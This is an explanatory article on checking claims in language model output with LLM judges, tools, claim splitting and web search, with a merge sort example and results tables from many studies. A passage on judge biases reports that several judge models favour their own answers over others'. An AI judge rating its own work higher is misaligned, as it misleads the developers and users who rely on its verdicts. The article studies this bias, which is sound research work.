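# Checking claims in language model outputs with tools, and using retrieval to vary the outputs

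## Claims, judges, tools and retrieval

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. The text usually contains claims, which are single statements that can each be true or false. For example, "The bridge opened in 1937 and is 2.7 kilometres long" contains two claims, and one could be true even if the other is false.

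Anyone who relies on text from a language model needs a way to find the wrong claims. A check is any procedure that returns a verdict on a claim or a whole answer, such as looking up a date, redoing a sum, running code, or having a computer go through a proof line by line. People can do this, but it takes time and money, so developers often use a second language model, called a judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) popularised the practice under the name "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Judges now score systems in evaluations, supply the preferences from which other models learn, and pick the best of several drafts before a user sees one.

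### What a judge does

*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines three formats for judges. A pointwise judge receives a request x and one response y, and returns a score s(x, y). A pairwise judge receives two responses to the same request and selects the better one. A listwise judge receives three or more and selects the best.

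When a judge compares systems in pairs, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of systems, so 20 systems need 190 comparisons per question. Scoring each response separately avoids this growth, but Zheng and colleagues point out that single scores can miss small differences between responses and may shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise comparison also suits factual work less well because it picks a winner even when both answers are wrong. With either method, a developer can give the judge a reference answer, but often none exists, since a system that already had the right answer would have less need of a judge.

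### How to test a judge

Researchers test a judge on cases with reference labels, which are verdicts taken as correct. Some labels come from people. Others come from how the data was built. For example, if a researcher inserts an error into one of two sound responses, the other is better by construction. Agreement is the share of cases in which the judge's verdict matches the label. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) note in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* that guessing gives about 50% agreement in the pairwise format.

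Agreement can flatter a judge. Suppose that 90 of 100 answers are correct and a judge passes all 100. Its agreement is 90%, and it has found no errors. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, removes the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck alone, given how often each rater returns each verdict. In the example both are 0.9, so κ is 0. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and warn that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a widely used set of human preferences, goes with a κ of only about 0.48. The chance correction can hardly explain all of that drop, because 85% agreement gives a κ of 0.70 if two responses win equally often. The 85% excludes pairs that people called a tie, and the κ probably includes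 them.

Counting the two kinds of error separately also helps. A false alarm is a true claim or correct answer that the check rejects, and a false pass is a false claim or wrong answer that it accepts. The judge in the example made ten false passes and no false alarms. Someone screening medical advice will care much more about false passes than someone ranking holiday itineraries will.

A judge's score depends just as much on what the labels record. MT-Bench's labels record which response people preferred, while those in JudgeBench, another test set, record which response is correct. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, matched the human preference in 84% of the MT-Bench comparisons that Norman and colleagues scored, but only 66% of JudgeBench's labels. A judge can therefore agree with people's preferences and still be poor at identifying wrong answers. The best judges in the same test,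 Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, reached about 96% on JudgeBench without tools, so not every judge needs help with every question.

### Where a text-only judge goes wrong

A text-only judge uses only what it knows and its own written reasoning. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that when training ends, a model's knowledge is "frozen into its parameters", the numbers that training sets, and can be incomplete, wrong or out of date. The judge has never seen yesterday's news or a company's internal files. If an answer correctly names a minister who took office last week, a judge whose training ended last year may well reject it.

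Supplying the right answer does not always fix this. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced reference answers with different ones and told judges to grade by the new reference. Many judges went on grading by what they already knew. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96% accuracy to 36%, but GPT-5 lost less than three points on each of the four question sets. The random replacements were often absurd, and plausible ones lowered accuracy less. Still, a developer who updates an answer key can't assume that the judge will follow it. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that judges without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit, while judges that rely on references alone mark down correct answers that the references omit.

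Counting and arithmetic cause a different kind of failure, in which no knowledge is missing. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a user asks for a letter to a friend, entirely in capitals, with the letter O appearing at least 40 times. A text-only judge, Qwen3-8B, counted line by line and got 23 for the first response and 20 for the second, but labelled the second as having more and chose it. A few lines of code gave 58 and 60, and also showed that the second response was not all in capitals. Counting letters is awkward for language models because they process text as tokens, which often span several letters.

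A judge can wrongly assess answers to a problem that it can solve. Zheng and colleagues describe an elementary maths question that GPT-4 answered correctly when given only the question. When asked to judge two candidate answers, GPT-4 followed their mistakes and misjudged them.

Judges also have preferences that have nothing to do with truth. A judge can easily miss one false claim in a long response full of facts, and may then rate the response on how well it is written. Researchers have catalogued a number of such biases, and their findings have changed considerably since 2023.

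Early judges often favoured whichever response came first. The usual remedy is to ask twice with the order swapped, and to count a win only if the same response wins both times. Among recent judges, this position bias depends heavily on the model. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first response's win rate differed from an even split, and found values from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19 for Qwen 3 8B. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that judges released in 2026 hardly change their verdicts when the order is swapped. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that reason at length before answering as almost immune, but GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, both reasoning models, still differed from an even split by eight or nine points in the test by Norman and colleagues. In *PRIMEAPE*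 (2026), a multilingual test whose judges include several small or older models, the first position had an advantage in every language.

*Length and style.* The evidence on length is less consistent. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. *PRIMEAPE* reports that when people called a comparison a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer response 69% of the time. Lukassen and colleagues point out that padding may look thorough or long-winded, so a judge could favor or penalize length, and an average near zero could hide both effects. They also tested typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. They cite earlier work in which fake references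 swayed both language model judges and human ones. Fake references are more worrying for fact-checking because a text-only judge can't look them up.

A judge may favour text that it wrote itself, but this is hard to measure. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a judge that gives its own answers high marks may be biased, or its answers may be better. Telling these apart requires an independent measure of quality. Results still conflict. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), 8 of 20 models favoured their own output, 9 marked it down, and 3 showed no clear bias either way. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which concerns medical answers, all eight judges favoured their own answers, placing them on average 1.22 ranks higher than the other judges did. This measure probably exaggerates the bias a little, because a judge that moves its own answer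 up pushes the others down. But that does not easily explain why all eight favoured their own answers, and a builder has reason not to let a model grade its own work unsupervised.

### What happens in a tool call

A tool is an outside program that a model can call, such as a search engine, a database or an interpreter for the programming language Python. The word "call" can mislead, because the model only ever writes text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of developer documentation, is blunt about it: "The model never runs anything on its own." The exchange goes like this:

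1. The developer's software sends the model the text to judge, with a description of each available tool and the inputs it takes.
2. The model writes either an answer or a request, for instance a search query or some lines of code.
3. An outside program carries out the request, on the developer's computers or on the model provider's.
4. The output goes back into the model's context, the text that the model works from when it writes its next words.
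5. The model continues, with another request or with its verdict.

In the example of the letter to a friend, the judge sent the Python interpreter code that counts capital Os and tests for lower-case letters. The interpreter returned two counts and two true-or-false values, and the judge then chose the first response. Xu and colleagues describe a judge's whole record as a repeating sequence of reasoning, code and output that ends in a verdict. By default, the model decides whether to call a tool, so a judge with access to search may return a verdict without searching. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Function calling*, explains how to force a call.

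The division of labour also limits what a tool can guarantee. The interpreter showed only that one text contains 58 capital Os. The model decided that this was the right thing to count and that the first response is better. A search tool guarantees less, because its output is a page of text that someone has to interpret. In the fact-checking tool of Findeis and colleagues, the language model decides whether the search results support a claim, and nothing else verifies the information found on the web.

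A tool's output can be true and still lead to a false verdict. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, had judges review answers that cited internet standards, some of which a newer standard had replaced. Given only the texts of the old and new documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. When it also received a line from a record that lacked those replacements and listed the old documents as in force, it caught 1 of the 24. The judges also caught fewer than from the texts alone when the line read only "no replacement recorded", which was accurate. The lookup showed only that the record had no entry for a replacement, but the judges concluded that no replacement existed.

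### Retrieval before writing

Everything so far applies to text that already exists, but outside information can also be supplied earlier. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model documents found by search before it writes its answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term for a system that combines a retriever, which finds passages, with a generator, which writes.

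The work begins before anyone asks a question. Software cuts a collection of documents into passages and builds an index of them; Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. When a question arrives, the retriever looks for the passages that match it best, either by shared words or by comparing vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning. The generator then receives the question together with the top few passages. In one of the two original versions, the probability of an answer y to a question x was

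p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the retrieved passages z. The first factor is the weight that the retriever gives a passage, and the second is the probability that the generator writes y with that passage at hand. Change the passages and the likely answers change with them, even though the generator stays the same.

In the simplest systems today, software pastes the retrieved passages into the prompt, and the language model has no part in the search. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) contrasts this with agentic RAG, in which the model decides what to retrieve and uses search as one of its tools. Agentic RAG uses the same loop of request and output as a judge does, but the model writes an answer instead of grading one.

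Outside information can be used to check a text after a model has written it, or to change what the model writes. Lewis and colleagues added retrieval in the hope of making generated text more factual, and they also found that the text was more diverse than that of a similar model without retrieval. Checking should be judged by whether its verdicts are correct, and retrieval for variety by whether it raises output diversity, which is how much a set of generated answers differs in content under some stated measure. Diverse answers can still be mostly wrong, so combining the two uses is attractive. But if both use the same documents, an answer that repeats an error from a retrieved page will pass a check against that page.

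## Splitting a text into claims that can be checked

Most procedures for checking a text with tools start by splitting it into single claims, rewriting each so that it makes sense on its own, and discarding opinions. They then sort the remaining claims by the kind of evidence they need and send each to a suitable check. Splitting helps because one paragraph may contain a date, a percentage and a statement about code, which all need different evidence. A single verdict on the whole paragraph also wouldn't show which part to fix.

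The next three sections check the claims in this passage, which is the kind of thing a coding assistant might write:

> John von Neumann described merge sort in 1945. The function below runs in O(n log n) time and keeps equal items in their original order. It cut our sorting time from 3.0 to 2.4 seconds, a 25% reduction.

```python
def merge_sort(items):
    if len(items) <= 1:
        return items
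    middle = len(items) // 2
    left = merge_sort(items[:middle])
    right = merge_sort(items[middle:])
    merged = []
    while left and right:
        if left[0] < right[0]:
            merged.append(left.pop(0))
        else:
            merged.append(right.pop(0))
    return merged + left + right
```

Merge sort cuts a list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the two sorted halves. In the code, `pop(0)` removes the first item of a list and returns it. O(n log n) means that the running time grows no faster than n log n, where n is the number of items, so doubling a long list should slightly more than double the time.

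### From sentences to claims

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, which splits a text into claims one sentence at a time. A language model first removes anything that nobody could verify, then looks for ambiguity. In "They will update the policy next year", for example, a reader needs to know who "they" are, which policy this is, and when the sentence was written. If readers who saw the surrounding text would probably agree on the meaning, the model writes that meaning into the sentence. Otherwise Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear. Finally, the model splits what is left into claims, usually with square brackets around details it inferred from the context, since these are less reliable than what the text states.

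In the merge sort passage, "the function below" has to become the name of the function. "It" probably means the same function, although it could mean merge sort in general. "Our" is harder, because nothing in the passage says who the writer is. A reasonable list of claims looks like this:

| | Claim, rewritten to stand alone | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | John von Neumann described merge sort in 1945. | Historical sources, found by search |
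| 2 | The function `merge_sort` runs in O(n log n) time. | The code, through timing and analysis |
| 3 | The function `merge_sort` keeps equal items in their original order. | The code, through tests or a proof |
| 4 | The writer's sorting time was 3.0 seconds before the change. | The writer's logs |
| 5 | The writer's sorting time was 2.4 seconds after the change. | The writer's logs |
| 6 | A fall from 3.0 to 2.4 seconds is a 25% reduction. | A calculation |
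| 7 | The function caused the fall in sorting time. | The old and new code, run on the same data and computer |

Nobody can check the two measured times without the logs. A search engine won't find them, and timing the function on another computer would measure something else. The procedure should abstain on both times, returning no verdict and leaving them to someone who has the logs. The percentage depends only on the two times as stated, so it can be checked without the logs. The passage also relies on the unstated assumption that the function sorts a list correctly, which a splitter that works only from the text would not list.

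The splitter should leave out opinions, such as a remark that the code is elegant, though this passage contains none. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) uses four labels for this step: factual claim, opinion, not a claim, and other. Of its 678 labelled claims, 661 were factual, so a filter that discarded nothing would score 97.5%. A builder should test the filter on text with many opinions.

Some statements are factual in form but can't be checked as written. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, give the example "This is not considered overpopulation", with no indication of what "this" refers to. They collected examples from 14 fact-checking datasets and had a language model screen the statements without their source documents, which removed about 42% of the examples as ambiguous or unverifiable. People later found another 159 ambiguous cases among the 1,749 that remained.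 About a tenth of those involved differences in precision, such as 1000.3 in the document and 1000 in the statement. Claims that contain numbers should therefore be checked with a stated tolerance.

Some evidence supports matching the check to the kind of claim. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) rewrote models' explanations to help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Changing only the style did not help. Comparing several attempts and pointing out where they disagreed helped with maths problems, and adding the results of outside fact-checking helped with factual questions.

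### How splitting goes wrong

The most common fault is lost context. In an example from *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an answer included the prediction that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE, a fact-checking system from 2024, extracted the drop without the condition, so a check would assess a prediction that wasn't in the answer. Four annotators reviewed 451 claims extracted by SAFE and found 12.68% of them incomplete. Of these, half had lost a condition and 38% contained an ambiguous term.

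Missing context can also produce the right verdict from the wrong evidence. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a splitter that reduces a sentence about Miller, "the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies", to the claim that people have described Miller as an architect. A search might then support the claim with evidence about a building architect named Miller. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes the same problem in a whole paragraph, which mixes facts about different people who share a name. FActScore, a 2023 measure that splits a text into short facts and reports the percentage that a source supports, gives the paragraph 100% because each fact is true of someone.

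Putting context back also has a drawback. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DNDSCORE*, point out that splitting and rewriting conflict, since splitting isolates a fact and rewriting adds information to it. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, illustrate the problem with a text that places France in Europe and gives its population in 2026 as 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments. If only the year is wrong, a splitter that keeps the whole population statement together produces two claims, one of them false, so the text scores 50%. TriQua separates the population figure from its two qualifiers, the year and the exclusion, which gives four units, three of them correct, and a score of 75%. The same text with the same error gets different scores, so factuality scores are comparable only if the same splitter produced them.

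Claims can be split into smaller and smaller claims, with no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson split the claim that California and New York banned plastic bags into one claim per state, and show that the splitting could continue to "California exists". Such trivial claims are nearly always true, so including many of them can raise the score of a text whose important claims are wrong.

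Checking small claims separately can also miss a false inference that true statements suggest together. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, had a language model retell accurate summaries of books and television episodes with the same events in a misleading order. In one story, a man's violence comes before a break-up. The retelling puts the woman's outing with another man first, so the violence looks like a response to it. The test measured whether a method scored accurate summaries higher than misleading ones, with 50% as chance. FActScore reached 50.45%. GPT-4o mini, which FActScore used to check claims, reached 64.23% when it compared the whole texts. That is still poor, and newer models may well do better, but a method that checks each event separately cannot detect that the order is wrong.

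The merge sort passage has a small version of this problem, because the word "cut" implies that the function caused the change. A splitter could easily list the two times and the percentage but omit the causal claim. If the writer also bought a faster computer that week, both times could be accurate and the sentence still misleading.

### How well splitters do

Metropolitansky and Larson ran four splitters, all using GPT-4o, on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. They checked whether each claim followed from the text and its context, and measured how many checkable details the claims captured and how many uncheckable details they left out. They also measured how often missing context did no harm when a search-based system checked the claim.

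| Splitter | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable details captured | Uncheckable details left out | Claims unharmed by missing context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |

The same team designed Claimify and the tests, and a language model did most of the scoring, so Claimify's lead over the other methods deserves some caution. The differences in coverage are too large for these problems to explain. VeriScore almost never adds a claim that isn't in the text, but it misses nearly half of the checkable details. DnD captures the most checkable details but also keeps most of the uncheckable material.

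Manual checks also suggest that splitting seldom introduces made-up content. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people read 410 claims from 15 responses and found one that misstated its source and 13 that made no sense on their own. *VetScore* (2026) reports faults in 11 of 120 text segments from answers to veterinary questions, mostly slight changes of meaning or incomplete splitting. Correcting them changed the score by an average of 0.07 in the faulty segments and 0.006 across all 120. Both samples are small and may have missed rare faults that matter.

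Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, show why a single quality score is a poor way to choose a splitter. They wrote three prompts that told a model, Llama 3.1 70B, to list the claims relevant to a topic, working through each response three sentences at a time. Two people labelled 100 examples for each of two tasks, and a third broke ties. One task was to rate the quality of a claim from 1 to 5, and the other was to count the relevant claims that the splitter had missed. A judge model then did the same for a sample of 6,000 cases:

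| Prompt | Quality of claims (1 to 5) | Missing claims |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 4.58 | 0.06 |
| P2 | 4.67 | 0.24 |
| P3 | 4.69 | 0.25 |

P3 has the highest quality score and P1 the lowest, but P3 misses about four times as many claims as P1. The judge's ratings correlated only moderately with people's, at 0.60 for quality and 0.68 for missing claims, so the 0.11 gap in quality may mean little, though the gap in missing claims is harder to dismiss. Wright and colleagues chose P3 because they were measuring how varied the claims were, and they planned to discard some claims anyway to make models comparable. Someone who wants to find errors has more reason to choose P1, because nobody will check a claim missing from the list.

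### Whether splitting improves the verdict

Long claims are worth splitting because a checker can overlook one false part. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that strong evidence for two parts of a three-part claim can obscure evidence against the third. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the same failure where a splitter left a complex statement whole.

Against this, every extra claim brings another chance of a bad split or a bad search. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, express the trade-off as

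gain = A(parts) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e)

where A is the checker's accuracy on claims of a given complexity, e is the chance that a single search goes wrong, and E is the combined error from splitting and from many searches. Suppose that e is 5% and E is 12%. A weak checker that is right on 70% of whole claims and 85% of their parts gains about 8 percentage points from splitting. A strong checker that goes from 90% to 93% loses about 4. These numbers are invented, and Hu and colleagues did not measure E separately, but their results follow the same pattern. On single claims from Wikipedia, the finest splitting raised a weak checker, AlignScore, from 54.8% to 56.9% balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims. It lowered a stronger one, MiniCheck, from 80.0% to 71.1%.

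Longer texts gain more from splitting, but some methods can still lower the score. On ChatGPT responses that averaged 67 tokens, GPT-4o mini scored 65.3% without splitting, 67.3% with VeriScore's method and 57.9% with FActScore's finer one. When a model reviewed FActScore's splits for errors and revised them, the score rose to 67.0%.

Splitting short claims before checking them has not become worthwhile with stronger models. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's results, at two to four times the cost. Two years later, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger tested Qwen3.5-397B on short claims with the evidence supplied. Its F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and false passes, was 86.2% without splitting and between 81.1% and 85.9% with three splitters. Much of the loss came from false alarms, because one rejected part was enough to reject the whole claim.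 Supplying the evidence gave splitting little chance to help, since a separate search for each part may find better material.

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting claims raised F1 by about 6 points on one dataset when each part came with its own evidence, but the gain almost vanished when every part came with the same evidence for the whole claim. For numerical claims, *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting into yes-or-no questions lowered accuracy, mainly because some questions were about side issues and misled the model.

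When splitting a claim lowers accuracy, checking the evidence against the full claim can recover some of the loss. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, had small models break claims into who, what, when, where, why and how. On short claims from the FEVER dataset, this cut the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 88.7% to 61.1%. Checking the extracted evidence against the full claim raised it to 78.7%. Across the ten comparisons where splitting had lowered accuracy, this check recovered about half of the loss.

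Splitting the merge sort passage is worthwhile because no single source could settle all seven claims. There is little reason to split it further, for instance by separating von Neumann's name from the year. Whoever combines the verdicts should also reread the last sentence as a whole, because the word "cut" links the measurements to the function.

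## Checking factual claims by search

A search check looks for documents that could settle a claim, such as the claim that John von Neumann described merge sort in 1945.

### The steps

A search check starts with one claim that makes sense on its own.

1. A language model writes one or more queries, such as "von Neumann merge sort 1945" or "earliest sorting program manuscript". The second query leaves out the name and date, so it could also find pages that credit someone else.
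2. A search engine returns results, usually a title, a link and a snippet, which is a short extract from the page. Some systems also download the full pages.
3. A model compares the claim with the results and returns a verdict.
4. If the results don't settle the claim, the model writes another query, until it reaches a verdict or runs out of budget.
5. Software lists the verdicts for the whole text or combines them into a score.

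The third step needs exactly defined labels, and *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) defines three in its evaluation prompt. Evidence supports a claim if it entails the claim with the same entity, relation, value and period. It contradicts the claim if it directly supports an incompatible value or a denial. Anything else is "not enough information". A page that dates von Neumann's work on merge sort to 1955 would contradict the claim, while a biography that never mentions sorting would be labelled "not enough information".

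Claims that are nearly correct are hard to check by search. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) gives the example "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922". Einstein received the 1921 prize in 1922, so pages on the subject contain both years and a model can easily match the wrong one.

The usual score is precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. A model could get 100% by making one safe claim, so some scores also reward quantity. *FactCorrector* (2026) gives the formulas, which come from SAFE, the 2024 fact-checking system:

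P = S / N,  R = min(S / K, 1),  F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

Here N is the number of claims, S is the number supported, and K is how many supported claims a reader would want. Suppose a text has eight claims, of which six are supported, one is contradicted and one is unsettled. Precision is 75%, and with K = 10 the combined score is 67%. The unsettled claim lowers the score as much as the contradicted one, so a builder should also report the three counts. K also doesn't reflect which facts matter. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead collects important facts from retrieved documents and measures how many of them the answer covers.

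### A repeated attribution and a primary source

A search for the claim that von Neumann invented merge sort in 1945 quickly finds reference pages that contain it. These pages are secondary sources because their writers are reporting what someone else found, so ten pages with the same sentence may all be based on one book.

The primary source is a 23-page manuscript in von Neumann's handwriting, a scan of which the computer scientist Donald Knuth posted online as *von Neumann's manuscript (spring 1945)* (2021). Knuth had analysed it in *Von Neumann's First Computer Program* (1970) as a sorting program for a planned computer, the EDVAC. Priestley (2018), in *Routines of Substitution*, describes it more specifically as a routine that "meshes" two sequences of data, which von Neumann intended as part of a larger program for what is now called merge sort.

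The claim therefore holds up with the verb "described", which is fair for a merging routine written as part of a planned merge sort. "Invented" would also require evidence that nobody had the idea earlier, which von Neumann's manuscript can't provide. "Published" would be wrong, since Knuth thinks von Neumann probably never meant to publish the program. Goldstine and von Neumann's *Planning and Coding of Problems for an Electronic Computing Instrument* gave a detailed description in 1948.

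In this case the best evidence is the hardest for software to use. The scanned pages are images, and the only machine-readable text in the file is Knuth's cover note, which mentions neither sorting nor merging. A check that reads only text would return "not enough information" for the primary source and "supported" for the copied sentence. It might also count Knuth, Priestley and the American Philosophical Society's online exhibit *The first stored program for a computer* as three independent sources, although all three describe the same manuscript. Their expert readings are useful, but if the manuscript were misdated, all three could be wrong.

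### Support and truth

A document can support a false claim. For example, a web page that wrongly dates merge sort to 1955 supports the claim that merge sort dates from 1955. So judging whether a claim is true means also considering how far the source can be trusted and what other sources contain.

Whether to check that a claim is true or that the source supports it depends on the purpose. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract wants only claims that the contract supports, not additions, even true ones. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) checks summaries against the original document and web pages together. This is reasonable for finding false statements, but a true statement that the summarizer added from elsewhere can pass.

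Research reports raise the opposite problem. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores how well each cited source supports its claim, so a report that faithfully repeats poor sources could score very well. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) object that checking citations misses uncited claims and fails to catch sources that are outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) has a model search beyond the citations and label each statement right, wrong or unknown, though "right" still means only that the sources the model found support the statement.

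### SAFE and human labels

Many current systems build on SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Wei and colleagues presented in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). SAFE splits a response into individual facts, rewrites each to stand alone, and drops any that are irrelevant to the question. For each remaining fact, a model writes Google queries, five by default, and judges whether the result snippets support the fact.

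Wei and colleagues found that SAFE's verdicts matched human labels on 72.0% of 16,011 facts. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE was right in 76 of 100 audited disagreements. Wei and colleagues called this performance "superhuman". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic, replied that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker.

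The 72.0% measures how often SAFE agreed with the labels, some of which were wrong, so it is not SAFE's accuracy. The other 28% of facts were in dispute. If the audited cases were typical, SAFE was right on about 76% of the disputed facts, or 21% of all facts. Adding the 72% on which SAFE and the labels agreed gives an accuracy of about 93%, but only if every shared verdict was correct. The audit covered only disagreements, so it could not reveal mistakes that SAFE and the labels shared. If a tenth of the shared verdicts were wrong, SAFE's accuracy would be about 86%.

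The labels, which came from the data behind FActScore, were also based only on preset Wikipedia pages, whereas SAFE searched the web. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had three people label 786 facts from generated biographies, with the whole internet available to them. SAFE agreed with the majority label on 84.48% of the facts and FActScore on 69.97%.

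Zhao and colleagues' own method, BAFE, reached 89.31%. It compares each fact with a Wikipedia page and runs one web search if the page doesn't support the fact. BAFE cost about $0.07 per response, against $0.49 for SAFE, and took 7 minutes instead of 29. They attribute its better verdicts to the fuller context in Wikipedia articles, and found that SAFE's five queries often returned duplicate results. Wikipedia is unusually well suited to checking biographies, so checking it first may not work for a claim about a company's latest product.

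### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Seo and colleagues examined how much faulty labels affect tests of fact-checking models. The tests supply the document, so the models only compare the claim with the evidence and don't search for it. Four language models judged the 1,749 examples left after the first round of filtering. Where a model's verdict differed from the original label, the researchers used three judge prompts to assess whether its reasoning was complete, logical and faithful. People then inspected the 344 examples that passed all three checks.

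Besides the 159 ambiguous examples (9.1% of the whole set), they found 117 wrong labels (6.7%) and only 68 clear errors by the models. In one ambiguous case, the document and the statement used "Red Devils" and "United", both of which can mean the football club Manchester United. An annotator who didn't know this could reasonably decide that the document did not support the statement.

Seo and colleagues warn against applying the combined 16% figure to the original datasets, because they had filtered and rebalanced the examples. The figure is probably too low even for their own set, since no human reviewed the examples where all four models matched the label.

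Correcting the labels changed the models' ranking. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first among models that received only instructions. OpenAI's o1 did better than Claude when its prompt included nine worked examples. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, was 88.7, compared with 81.2 for MiniCheck. The gap was widest on CoverBench, whose claims need more complex reasoning. There, o1 scored 75.1 and MiniCheck 59.3.

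All these models are now old, but adding worked examples helped nearly every one and is easy to try. The ranking may slightly favour general language models, because four such models selected the labels for review, though Seo and colleagues left those four out of the ranking.

Two checkers with similar scores can be wrong about different claims. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo with Bespoke-7B, a much smaller checker with similar balanced accuracy. The two often disagreed on single cases and produced different proportions of false alarms and false passes. One could underestimate another system's error rate while the other overestimated it. In the tests by Seo and colleagues, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on 85.3% of the clear examples but only 69.2% of the ambiguous ones, so disagreement between two strong checkers is a reason to look more closely at a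 claim's wording.

### What newer systems changed

Later systems mostly try to search less often or read more of what they find. After each search, FIRE either gives a verdict or writes another query. VeriFastScore collects evidence sentence by sentence, then uses a trained model to extract and check all the claims. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes this extraction and checking as roughly a single pass. FaStFact accepts the model's own verdict when the model's confidence is above 0.995, and reads full web pages for the other claims.

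EAVer checks the whole response as one task. It groups claims about the same subject, searches only for groups that contain a doubtful claim, and writes a short summary of the evidence to use when checking later claims. On a separate set of responses, between 23.5% and 66.5% of the links that older methods retrieved for a response were repeats, compared with 0.3% for EAVer.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues compared the methods on FaStFact-Bench, which has 6,954 human-labeled claims. False passes here are the share of unsupported claims that a method accepted. The search counts are averages over this test and a second one.

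| Method | Searches per response | False passes | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 65.6% | 62.1 |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 48.1% | 69.3 |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50.3% | 60.9 |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36.3% | 65.0 |
| EAVer, with Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 35.9% | 74.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 42.1% | 72.2 |

More searching did not mean fewer false passes. But the older search methods ran on GPT-4.1, so Opus's lead over them in macro F1 may come more from Opus being a stronger model than from any drawback of search. EAVer's own team ran the comparison. On the second test, VeriFastScore had slightly fewer false passes than EAVer, at 38.3% against 41.6%. The most important result for a builder is that every method accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims.

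Unneeded searches can also do harm. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, found that web search worsened 32% of the descriptions GPT-OSS-120B had got right without it.

Research reports are harder to check because the evidence for one sentence may be spread across a long paper. DeepFact-Eval, the checker by Huang and colleagues, reads the whole report for context, then searches for relevant documents and summarizes them. It asks follow-up questions about each document to recover details the summary left out, and searches again if it still doesn't have enough evidence. On 621 claims from 15 reports, it judged 83.4% correctly using GPT-4.1 and 87.2% using GPT-5, compared with 55.9% for SAFE using GPT-4.1. Full checking with GPT-4.1 cost $1.16 per claim. Checking ten related claims together reduced this to $0.21, with 76.3% accuracy.

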